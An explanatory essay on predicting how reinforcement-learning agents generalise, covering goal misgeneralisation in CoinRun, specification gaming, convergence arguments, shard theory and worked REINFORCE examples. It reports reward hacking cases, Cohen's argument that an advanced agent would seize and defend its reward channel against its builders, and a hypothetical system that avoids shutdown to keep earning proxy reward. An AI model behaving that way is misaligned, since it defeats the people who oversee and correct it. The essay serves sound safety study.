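# Predicting how a trained agent will generalise: the reward function, the network and the details of training

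## What does a reward function leave open?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a reward function scores what it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high reward more probable. Training produces a policy, which is the trained network's mapping from what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. After training, the policy usually runs without reward, and some of the situations its users put it in will differ from any it met before. Generalisation is how the policy behaves in those new situations. AI safety researchers study generalisation because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working.

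The standard example comes from CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with only the pixels on the screen as input. In every level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at the game. The researchers then moved the coin to random accessible places, without training the agents further. The agents still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but they mostly went past the coin and on to the end of the level.

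In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and network, averaged over ten training runs, and got the same result. When they made the coin invisible, the average reward hardly changed, which suggests that their agents collected coins only by chance. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained picked up the coin more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may be slightly too strong to say that those agents ignore the coin.

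The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each occurs. In this case, it contained only levels with the coin at the right. Moving the coin is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in training and those met later. Going right was a proxy for reaching the coin. It coincided with reward throughout training, but once the coin was moved, the agent could go right without earning reward.

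### Why the reward could not choose

Suppose the designers had written a different rule, which gives a reward of 10 for reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin lies in training, whether or not a coin is there. On every training level, this rule gives the same reward at the same moment as the original. The training algorithm uses only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so with the same initial weights and random draws, the two rules would produce networks with identical weights. It would make no sense to ask whether such a network had learned from the coin rule or the right-hand rule.

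This is called underspecification, meaning that training does not single out one solution among several that behave differently elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe it in terms of a network's parameters. Two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data but disagree on the test data, and the training score does not distinguish them. "Reach the coin" and "go right" are the most obvious candidates, but "go to the tall wall" also fits the training levels. Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests before they could prefer "go right" to "go to the tall wall" as a description of what their agents did.

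Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this point as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal on that level is also optimal for the true goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy. The theorem measures performance by return, which is the total discounted reward over an episode, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than a constant C. Let distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and let training find some policy whose average true return is within ε of the best. If α is no greater than ε, at least one of the policies that training might find is optimal for the proxy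 in deployment and falls short of the best possible true return there by more than βC.

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most α, and a training process with a tolerance of ε may accept it. In the original CoinRun experiment α is zero, so even a perfect optimiser with no tolerance could return the agent that runs to the right.

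The theorem establishes that the wrong policy is possible, but the paper states explicitly that it does not model which policy training will return. Each run ends with one particular network, so something determines which one. The usual term is inductive bias, which means whatever makes a learning system prefer one solution over others that fit its training equally well. It includes the effects of the network's architecture and the training algorithm. The random initial weights also affect the result.

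Langosco and colleagues offer a partial account of this. They name two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for goal misgeneralisation, their term for what happened in CoinRun. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over, and there must be a proxy that tracks the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. They expect the agent to learn the proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it rests on features that the network picks up more readily or because it is denser, meaning that progress towards it comes more often. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when they were plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them, including those it had no use for. The agent had often picked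 up keys on the way to reward, and it is at least plausible that this made collecting them easier to learn.

All this is reasonable, but so far it is a weak method of prediction. "Easier to learn" explains the CoinRun result only if one can measure ease without first looking at which goal the agent learned. Shah and colleagues concede that their own framework "does not predict in advance" whether training will produce the intended goal or the other one.

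The same gap appears in language models as well as in platform games. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a biased training set of multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer is always option A. Rewarding A is therefore correct on every question, but the resulting policy chooses answers by their position.

### The same gap in reading goals from behaviour

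A similar but older problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent might be a driver or a mouse in a maze. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) asked why this never gives a unique answer and sorted the reasons into two categories.

Representational unidentifiability is mostly harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, changes no decision, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that is the same everywhere also belongs in this category, because it makes any behaviour optimal. Experimental unidentifiability is serious, because the observed behaviour is optimal under two reward functions that would lead to different behaviour somewhere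 else.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a walled grid that takes the shortest path to a square, x, from wherever it starts. In the original maze, this behaviour fits both a reward only at x and an additional, smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever one of the shortest paths to x does. When the observer moves the walls, the agent's route in the new maze shows that y is worth something to it. In a further maze, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is no more than 4 steps away, which gives an idea of how much y is worth. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment can recover the reward function to any chosen precision, apart from harmless differences of scale. The number of environments needed is small and grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

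Shah and colleagues give a numerical example in which a booking assistant looks at flights Alice has chosen and searches for weights on cost, stops and night travel that explain her choices. In one case she took a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7, and turned down a night flight with one stop at 4 and a day flight with one stop at 8. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night, which give the three flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 give them scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the flight she chose scores highest under both sets. A second booking also fits both sets, since Alice again picked the flight without a stop. An assistant that settles on the wrong set will book her expensive night flights.

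Langosco and colleagues draw the parallel with training by noting that goal misgeneralisation can arise when the situations that would separate the intended goal from the learned one appear only after training. The parallel is limited because inverse reinforcement learning starts with known behaviour and an unknown reward, whereas the designers of CoinRun knew their reward function exactly but could not tell what behaviour it would produce elsewhere. Amin and Singh's proofs also assume an agent that behaves optimally for some fixed reward in every environment, which a trained network may not do. The same remedy, adding more environments, still applies, and moving the coin in a small share of the training levels does change what the agent learns.

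### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

People often confuse the CoinRun failure with specification gaming (often called reward hacking), in which an agent earns a high score through an unintended solution that satisfies the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine learning, includes a good example. Whidden, a programmer, was training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it each time the screen differed enough from all stored screens. The agent quickly found its way out of the starting room but then stayed in a corner of the first town, where animated water, flowers and passing characters changed the screen enough to keep earning it rewards. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

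The Pokémon agent did what its reward function rewarded, but that function poorly captured what Whidden wanted. The CoinRun reward function did not have this flaw, and the agent scores badly on it in levels where the coin has been moved. Langosco and colleagues use this score to distinguish specification gaming, where the agent does well on the reward function, from goal misgeneralisation, where it does poorly. Shah and colleagues distinguish them by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming and only underspecified in goal misgeneralisation. They describe three objectives: the one the designers have in mind, the one they write down, and the one that best describes how the system behaves. Specification gaming is a gap between the first and second, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the second and third.

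Whidden needed a better reward rule, but rewriting the CoinRun rule would not have helped unless the levels changed too, because the rule already gave the correct reward on every existing level.

A poor score in a new setting does not by itself show that the agent learned the wrong goal. When Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent received, its skills failed to transfer. This is a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. In goal misgeneralisation the agent still acts competently, but towards the wrong goal. Telling the two apart requires separate tests. There is also a gap in the definitions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not how low a reward has to be to count as low.

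*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalise badly from that imperfect goal. AI safety researchers often call a wrong objective outer misalignment, and a wrong generalisation from a right objective inner misalignment. Sorting real cases into these categories is harder than the definitions suggest. The forum post *Pop quiz* describes asking more than ten full-time alignment researchers to classify two scenarios, the second of which was the first with more information added. A majority classed the first as outer misalignment, and almost everyone classed the second as inner. The post concludes that the sorting itself is misguided.

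Another post, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, offers a way round this difficulty by focusing on what caused the behaviour. If the agent is not trained in the new setting, the reward it would have received there cannot have influenced the policy. The policy can only have been shaped by the rewards the agent actually received and the way it generalises from them. This also helps with prediction, because it shifts attention from the reward function as a written rule, which covers every possible situation, to the much smaller set of rewards it produced in training.

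Even in specification gaming, the rewards an agent collects depend on its input as well as on the reward function. The flowers trapped the Pokémon agent because it received raw pixels. Dharna and colleagues remark that an agent told only that flowers were present, without their exact shape and colour, would not have been trapped this way.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether knowing an agent's training pipeline, the whole sequence of training stages it passes through, is enough to predict its behaviour in environments it has never seen. A broader question is which facts about training, besides the reward function, one must know to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, and when the reward function alone is enough.

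## When does the reward function alone predict what an agent does?

The reward function is enough to predict an agent's behaviour if training reliably produces the policy that earns the most reward. Anyone who knew the reward function and the rules of the environment could then work out that policy without knowing about the network or its training history. People often confuse this with a further claim, that trained agents come to seek reward. An agent seeks reward if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. A litter-collecting robot can earn a lot of reward without seeking it. If the robot did seek reward and found the button its trainers use to deliver it, it would press the button instead of picking up litter.

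The AI safety researcher Alex Turner denies that trained agents generally try to maximise reward. His claim mainly concerns policy gradient methods, which make actions followed by high reward more likely. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea put Turner's view to Michael Cohen in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Cohen studies how very capable agents would behave, and he expects them to pursue reward.

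### Proofs of convergence

For some algorithms, there are proofs that they reach the optimal policy. Value iteration is the simplest. It keeps a table that estimates how much future reward each state is worth, and it updates every entry over and over by the rule

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

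For example, an agent might be in a corridor of four squares, where leaving from square 1, at the left end, earns 5 and leaving from square 4, at the right end, earns 10. If γ is 0.9 and every table entry starts at zero, the first sweep gives square 1 a value of 5 and square 4 a value of 10. The second gives square 3 a value of 9 and square 2 a value of 4.5, which comes from the left exit. The third raises square 2 to 8.1, because moving right from there is now worth more than moving left, and the fourth raises square 1 to 7.29. The best move from every square is then to the right, and further sweeps change nothing.

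Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ, so the estimates approach the true values in any problem with finitely many states and actions. Value iteration requires the transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning, a related algorithm, learns from experience, but its convergence proof assumes that it tries every action in every state infinitely often, keeps a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and reduces the size of its corrections at a suitable rate.

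Turner replies that agents in the real world never explore like this. Value iteration would send a person across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug, because the drug's value spreads back through the table to wherever the person is. Real people can decline to try the drug, and then nothing reinforces taking it. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Even in the corridor, an agent that starts in square 1 and learns by trial and error may find the left exit, get the reward of 5 every time and never discover the reward of 10.

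This reply works against the theorems, but they give only sufficient conditions, and an agent can reach a very good policy without meeting them. In practice the results are mixed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes convergence to suboptimal policies as a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. It cites the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that many researchers have trained, for which a newer method found a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. A prediction of optimal behaviour based on the reward function would have been wrong about the earlier agents but closer for the later one.

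Predicting behaviour from the reward function alone works best where the convergence theorems nearly apply, as in a small maze where the agent visits every square many times. It also works well in board games, where the program can use the exact rules to look ahead. Cohen says in the interview that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is closer to optimal control than to full reinforcement learning because its programmers supplied the rules. But convergence applies only to states covered in training, and a table built from the original CoinRun levels has no entries for levels where the coin has moved.

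### Selection and the evolution analogy

A second argument is based on selection rather than theorems. Training keeps whatever scores highly, so after enough training the resulting policy should be one that aims at a high score. Cohen expresses this intuition in terms of capability, saying it would be strange for a system to collect far more reward than any person could without trying to.

Turner answers that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for everything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the goal or, if the goal is the only red object around, reaching red things. As in CoinRun, training leaves it underspecified which of these the agent learns to pursue, and reward itself is one more candidate.

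Cohen's best response uses a different task, in which an agent has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent can't know beforehand what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about what to aim for. For the purpose of prediction, an agent that does this well is maximising the score. The response is persuasive, but it depends on the variety of games and on the agent's continuing access to the score. Cohen accepts that an agent trained only on chess could become convinced that reward consists only of winning at chess, and others would simply describe that agent as wanting to win at chess.

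Turner's other reply is that the selection argument would also apply to human beings, and would wrongly predict that they try to maximise what natural selection favoured. It favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which means leaving more copies of one's genes, including copies in relatives. Yet people use contraception, and the taste for sweet food that once led them to scarce nutrition now makes them overweight. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) uses both examples to show that a trained system's objective need only agree with the training objective on the training data.

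The forum post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes a hypothetical offer to kill you and use your atoms to build an entity that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can. A fitness maximiser would accept, but hardly any human would. A commenter on the post adds that evolutionary psychologists stopped treating animals as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s, when Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that evolution had produced many specialised adaptations, each tracking something correlated with fitness, such as food, mates or kin. In reinforcement learning, such correlates are called proxies.

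*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* objects to the analogy, arguing that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure. If intelligent species regularly stopped reproducing, we would expect to find the ruins of their civilisations, and we know of none. This shows that humans do well by evolution's measure, but not whether doing well by it is their goal.

Other objections concern the mechanism. Unlike a reward function, fitness is not a fixed rule. In some conditions selection favours bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote, and in others it favours bacteria that save energy by making neither. Evolution also changes the genomes that build brains, whereas training adjusts the network itself. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that what an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when its generation dies,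 leaving only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits.

Cohen thinks evolution is too slow and has not finished. Sperm banks are so recent that selection has had no time to produce people who make full use of them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate a world with sperm banks, detect that a once reliable proxy fails there, and correct the policy before it encounters real ones. Someone who thought of moving the coin could do the same for CoinRun, but something would still have to make the training algorithm simulate that particular change.

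*Scheming AIs* (2023) imagines freezing human technology at its current level and letting natural selection continue for vastly longer. The people who came to dominate might value their genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. They might also have quite different long-term goals and pursue fitness to gain the power to achieve them. The analogy to machine learning would be closer if evolution selected directly among whole brains that could already represent all these goals.

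Even in this more favourable case, all three kinds of people could leave many descendants, so we cannot predict from the selection pressure alone which kind would prevail. The human example refutes the claim that whatever training selects for must become the agent's goal. It is much weaker evidence about how often that happens in networks, because evolution and network training differ in so many ways.

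### Agents defined as reward maximisers

Theorists can avoid these difficulties by defining the agent as a reward maximiser. AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. It gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, discards the programs that contradict its experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the rest. AIXI requires unlimited computation, so nobody can build it exactly. It pursues reward because it is defined to, so its behaviour is no evidence that a trained network would do the same. The reward function doesn't fully determine even AIXI's behaviour, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the choice of language gives AIXI an inductive bias.

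A broader tradition treats reward as sufficient for intelligence. In "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning", Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) trace part of this tradition to the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. They list the hypothesis among the assumptions that the field should question. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind proposed that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment would be enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. They assume an agent that is good at learning to maximise reward and ask what else it would have to learn. They say little about whether a particular training run would produce such an agent, or what that agent would do after the environment changed.

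Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, start from a similar ideal but argue for a more specific prediction. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two models of reward fit everything the agent has observed so far. In the distal model, reward depends on the number on the box, and therefore on the state of the world, while in the proximal model it depends on what reaches the computer.

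A capable agent would want to know which is right, and could test this by, for instance, holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The computer would register a 1, which would support the proximal model. The agent would then have reason to take control of the physical process that delivers its reward and defend it against anyone who might interfere, including the people who built the agent. This could happen even if the original reward function were flawless, which is why Cohen says in the interview that he dislikes the term "specification gaming". The term suggests that a more careful specification would have prevented the problem.

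The argument depends on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large inductive bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably accomplish it.
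6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.

The third assumption matters most for generalisation. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may find "reward comes from winning" far simpler than a model involving a computer and its memory, in which case the argument fails. So the forecast depends on the agent's reward, what it has experienced and which explanations its network favours. Cohen expects economically useful agents to model the real world and therefore to take the proximal model seriously.

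The agent must also keep receiving reward, or some other evidence about its goal, while it acts. When the hosts described a game much like CoinRun, Cohen answered that a rational agent would keep both hypotheses about its goal in mind, try one and immediately update on the result. He conceded that the agents in some of these experiments may no longer see any reward, in which case they could not update this way. He takes this as a sign that such agents will be of limited use. He may be right, but this is a forecast about which agents developers will build.

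Turner and Cohen also disagree about an agent that understands how its reward works but already pursues something else. Turner argues that an agent that cares about clearing litter would foresee that pressing the reward button could change its goals, so it would leave the button alone in order to keep clearing litter. Cohen argues that an agent need not value reward for its own sake, because one that deliberately maximises reward for any reason will behave in much the same way. They still disagree about whether the litter-clearing agent would have a reason to maximise reward, and we can't settle that from the reward function or from a proof about ideal agents.

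### Policies that learn while they run

An agent can also come to maximise reward in a quite different way, when a simple training algorithm produces a more sophisticated one inside the network. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A network with no input and no memory, trained by a policy gradient method, learns to pull the left lever if that one gives the reward. If someone then stops training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling left. Even if training resumes, it unlearns the old choice slowly.

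Suppose we use the same algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. The network receives a record of its recent rewards, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time. After training, its weights stay fixed, but when the rewarded lever changes again, the network pulls the wrong one a few times, gets no reward, and switches. The training algorithm only made rewarded actions more probable, but it produced a policy that adjusts its own behaviour to get reward. Policy gradient training can therefore lead to reward optimisation.

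Both networks got the same reward for pulling the correct lever, but they behave differently after the swap because one of them had memory, could observe its rewards and had encountered swaps in training. The CoinRun agents had no record of their rewards and encountered no comparable changes in training, so they had little opportunity to learn to adjust.

It is less clear that the recurrent network seeks reward in the stricter sense. Getting reward is the whole task in the lever problem, so we can't test this by offering the network reward without the task. A network that followed a short rule, "keep pulling the same lever unless it has recently stopped giving reward", would also behave much like one that estimated the probability of a swap. The difference hardly matters for predicting behaviour in the lever problem, but it could matter a great deal in a new environment where the agent finds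 another way to increase the reward signal. Experiments have begun to test how far language models have gone towards seeking reward in the stricter sense.

### What developers do about low scores

Researchers choose the algorithm, which the convergence argument treats as given. When an agent settles on a mediocre policy, they change the exploration method, the network or the training levels until the score improves, and they publish the methods that work. On this view, researchers are part of the optimisation process. Methods that miss available reward are likely to be replaced, so reward becomes a better guide to behaviour as the field advances, even if no individual agent cares about reward. The cartwheeling Half-Cheetah fits this view well.

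The argument gives a reason to expect different results from different training methods. Dreamer, for example, trains a policy inside a learned model of the environment, and its developers worked hard to make it collect reward in many settings. Langosco and colleagues only needed a method good enough to produce agents worth studying. If the argument is right about how much developer pressure matters, a maze agent trained with Dreamer should behave more like a reward maximiser than their maze agents did.

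But researchers mostly select for scores on the tasks they measure, so their selection can miss the same problems that training misses. An agent that only runs right in CoinRun would pass. Developers also change the reward function when they dislike the result, as Whidden did with his Pokémon agent. The reward function then predicts the behaviour partly because the developer adjusted it after seeing the behaviour, which is little help to someone who has to make the forecast beforehand.

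### Why the choice of reward function still matters

Even if trained agents seldom seek reward, a bad reward function can still ruin their behaviour, because the rewards it gives in training determine which actions become more probable. Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the scoring rule, which require a new rule, from glitches and omissions in the environment, which require repairs to the environment. They add that the boundary is fuzzy because the scoring rule and the environment together specify the task. Some flaws in the scoring rule are so natural that a careful designer might introduce them on purpose.

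Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study one of these, in which a reward function can give credit for a step towards a goal as if the step were valuable in itself. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

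Their main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental goal gives −1 and the terminal goal gives a large reward, M. In each state the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step. Moving from the instrumental goal leads straight to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The human wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent achieves by always moving.

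With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves waits an average of 100 steps in the common state, then spends one step at each goal. It earns 99 over 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer's proxy reward function is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 at the instrumental goal. Under the proxy, always moving earns 105 over 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

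Marklund and colleagues model the confusion as a proxy equivalent to (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, where the value of a state is the relative reward that an optimal agent can expect from there on. In the example with M = 100, a β of just over 2 per cent is enough to make staying the best policy. They prove in their first theorem that for any fixed minimum degree of mixing, however slight, a large enough M and a small enough ε produce this worst outcome.

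A designer might introduce the mixture deliberately, because rewarding progress speeds up learning. It can also arise when an algorithm learns a reward function from human choices. A common method shows people two short stretches of behaviour and assumes they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each stretch leaves the agent, so they favour a promising position even if nothing good has happened yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that link all the states, the method learns the value function itself, up to a constant. In the three-state example, the learned reward leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is barely more than 1 for small ε.

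Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the agent stopped at the top rung and stayed there. Once it had found the rung, staying brought repeated reward, so training made staying more probable. This explanation doesn't require the agent to want reward.

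The formal result assumes a policy that maximises the average proxy reward, so a weaker learner that never discovered the high-reward loop might do better. Marklund and colleagues say that their theorem covers only the three-state example and that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real settings. They expect trouble where the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a state on the way to them is easy to occupy but has little value in itself. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking a patient to go one minute without hand-washing, because a cured patient would leave and earn it nothing more. In another example, people want a system to shut down, but it earns proxy reward for steps towards shutting down, so it has an incentive to stay on and keep taking them.

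Skalse and colleagues analyse reward functions without assuming that training finds the best policy. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy reward never has a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning those two is better.

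The robot can only clean a room or leave it. Once the set of policies includes every one that chooses actions with some probability, Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them gives all policies the same value. With almost any imperfect proxy, training could therefore improve the score while making the true result worse. The proof doesn't show that training will do this, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

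## How does reward shape what a network comes to value?

The Atari agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed on the ladder because earlier rewards had made staying more likely. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that we should explain trained agents in general this way, because reward changes a network by strengthening the computations behind rewarded actions. On this view, we have to work out which computations the rewards strengthened to predict what an agent will do, because the reward function doesn't describe what the agent will want.

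Suppose a robot is trained to collect litter, and pressing a button delivers its reward. While the robot works, its network is processing where the litter is and how to pick it up, so the reward strengthens rules such as "if there is litter in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot may later learn what the button does. But it has never based a decision on that fact, so training has not strengthened any tendency to act on it.

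One could object that the robot might start with the thought "if putting litter away leads to reward, do it", which training would then strengthen. In reply, Turner imagines that the robot works in a blue room. The thought "if putting litter away leads to the wall being blue, do it" would fit the rewards just as well, but nobody expects the robot to start with it.

### The REINFORCE update

REINFORCE is the simplest policy gradient method. For each action the agent took, it changes the network's weights by the rule

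θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for all the weights, s is what the agent observed, a is the action it took, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. G is the return, the total reward that followed. The learning rate α is a small positive number that controls the size of the steps. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the gradient. It contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the logarithm of the action's probability rises as that weight increases.

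If the return G is positive, the update makes the action more probable in that situation, and doubling G doubles the change. If G is zero, nothing changes. Many practical versions subtract an estimate of the usual return from G, so actions that did worse than usual become less probable.

Reward enters the rule only through G, a single number that scales the whole step. The gradient determines how the step is divided among the weights, and it depends on the network and the action the agent took. Two networks that receive the same reward for the same action can therefore change in different ways.

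Under this rule, an action the agent never tries is never reinforced, however much reward it would have earned. But Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Turner's essay, notes that reinforcing one action can make a similar, untried action more probable as a side effect, because a network uses the same weights in many situations.

If a feature inside the network is inactive whenever the agent earns reward, the weights that connect it to the action don't change, so a thought that never occurs is never reinforced.

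Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. That isn't true of policy gradient methods in general, so in November 2022 he corrected the claim to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more probable in certain kinds of situations.

### Two features and one reward

Suppose an agent can go left or right and observes two features. The first, x₁, is positive when the coin is to the right and negative when it is to the left. The second, x₂, does the same for the end of the level. The log-odds of going right, meaning the logarithm of the probability of going right divided by the probability of going left, are

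w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero, so at first the agent goes right half the time. Going right earns 1 and going left earns 0.

Suppose that in training x = (1, 3), so both features point right but the signal from the end of the level is three times as strong as the coin's. The gradient for a move to the right is (1 − p)x, where p is the current probability of going right. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first rewarded move changes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.15) and raises p from 50 to 62 per cent. Neither feature influenced that first move, because both weights were zero. The reward therefore did more than strengthen an existing computation, since it gave both features an influence they didn't have before.

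Every further update adds some multiple of (1, 3), so the second weight is always three times the first. When the agent goes right 99 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 4.6 and the weights are about (0.46, 1.38). If we put the coin on the left, so that x = (−1, 3), the log-odds fall to about 3.68, and the agent still goes right about 97.5 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the coin gives the stronger signal, so x = (3, 1) in training. The weights end up at about (1.38, 0.46). When the coin is on the left, x = (−3, 1) and the agent goes left about 97.5 per cent of the time. Given the same random draws, the two agents would have received the same rewards and had the same score throughout training.

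A feature's contribution to the decision grows with the square of its strength. A feature three times as strong gets three times the weight, and the agent multiplies that weight by a signal three times as strong, so the feature contributes nine times as much. Even if the end's signal is only 20 per cent stronger than the coin's, the agent goes right about 70 per cent of the time when the coin is on the left.

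The order of training can reverse the result. Suppose the agent trains first with the end out of sight, so that x = (1, 0), until it goes right 99 per cent of the time, and then with x = (1, 3) until it goes right 99.9 per cent of the time. The weights end up at about (4.83, 0.69). When the coin is on the left, the agent then goes left about 94 per cent of the time, even though the end's signal is three times as strong as the coin's.

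This happens because the updates shrink as the agent improves. When p reaches 99 per cent, the factor 1 − p is fifty times smaller than at the start, so further updates do little to strengthen the agent's response to the end of the level. Researchers call this gradient starvation. A feature that already produces the right action shrinks the updates that would have strengthened other features.

This kind of prediction requires knowing what the network already represents, which features are strong, what the agent tries and what is rewarded first. The reward function alone doesn't provide any of this information. If the network had no signal for the coin, for example, x₁ would always be zero and w₁ would never change. Prediction is even harder in a real network because training also changes the features.

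### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Turner developed this account into shard theory, which they first applied to human values in 2022. A shard is a computation, shaped by past reinforcement, that influences decisions in certain situations. For example, when a baby tastes juice, the sugar triggers reward in its brain, which strengthens the habit of grabbing a juice pouch that is in view. Later the baby turns round, sees a pouch and drinks from it, which strengthens the habit of turning round when it believes there is juice behind it. Eventually the baby has a juice shard, a group of habits organised around its concept of juice. It has other shards for toys and adults, and its behaviour depends on which shards are active.

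Shard theorists describe shards as bidding for plans. In a simple mathematical version, each shard scores every action, the scores are weighted by how active each shard is, and the totals determine how likely the network is to take each action. LessWrong's topic page *Shard theory* adds that shards can become sophisticated enough for us to model them as negotiating with each other. This might explain why people act against their better judgement.

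The two-feature agent is about the simplest case. After training with x = (1, 3), it goes right when the coin is on the left and the end is on the right. If the end is out of sight, so that x = (−1, 0), only the coin affects its choice, and it goes left about 61 per cent of the time. The agent has a strong tendency towards the end and a weak one towards the coin, and the situation determines which appears in its behaviour, so it would be misleading to say that it wants only to reach the end.

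More boldly, shard theorists expect an agent's values to depend heavily on the order of its experiences, and they think designers could learn to choose a schedule of rewards that reliably produces the values they want. Some also expect the network's architecture to matter relatively little. This last claim is hard to reconcile with the two-feature example, where the result depended on how strongly each feature reached the decision. A coin might give a weak signal because it is small on the screen or because of how the network processes images.

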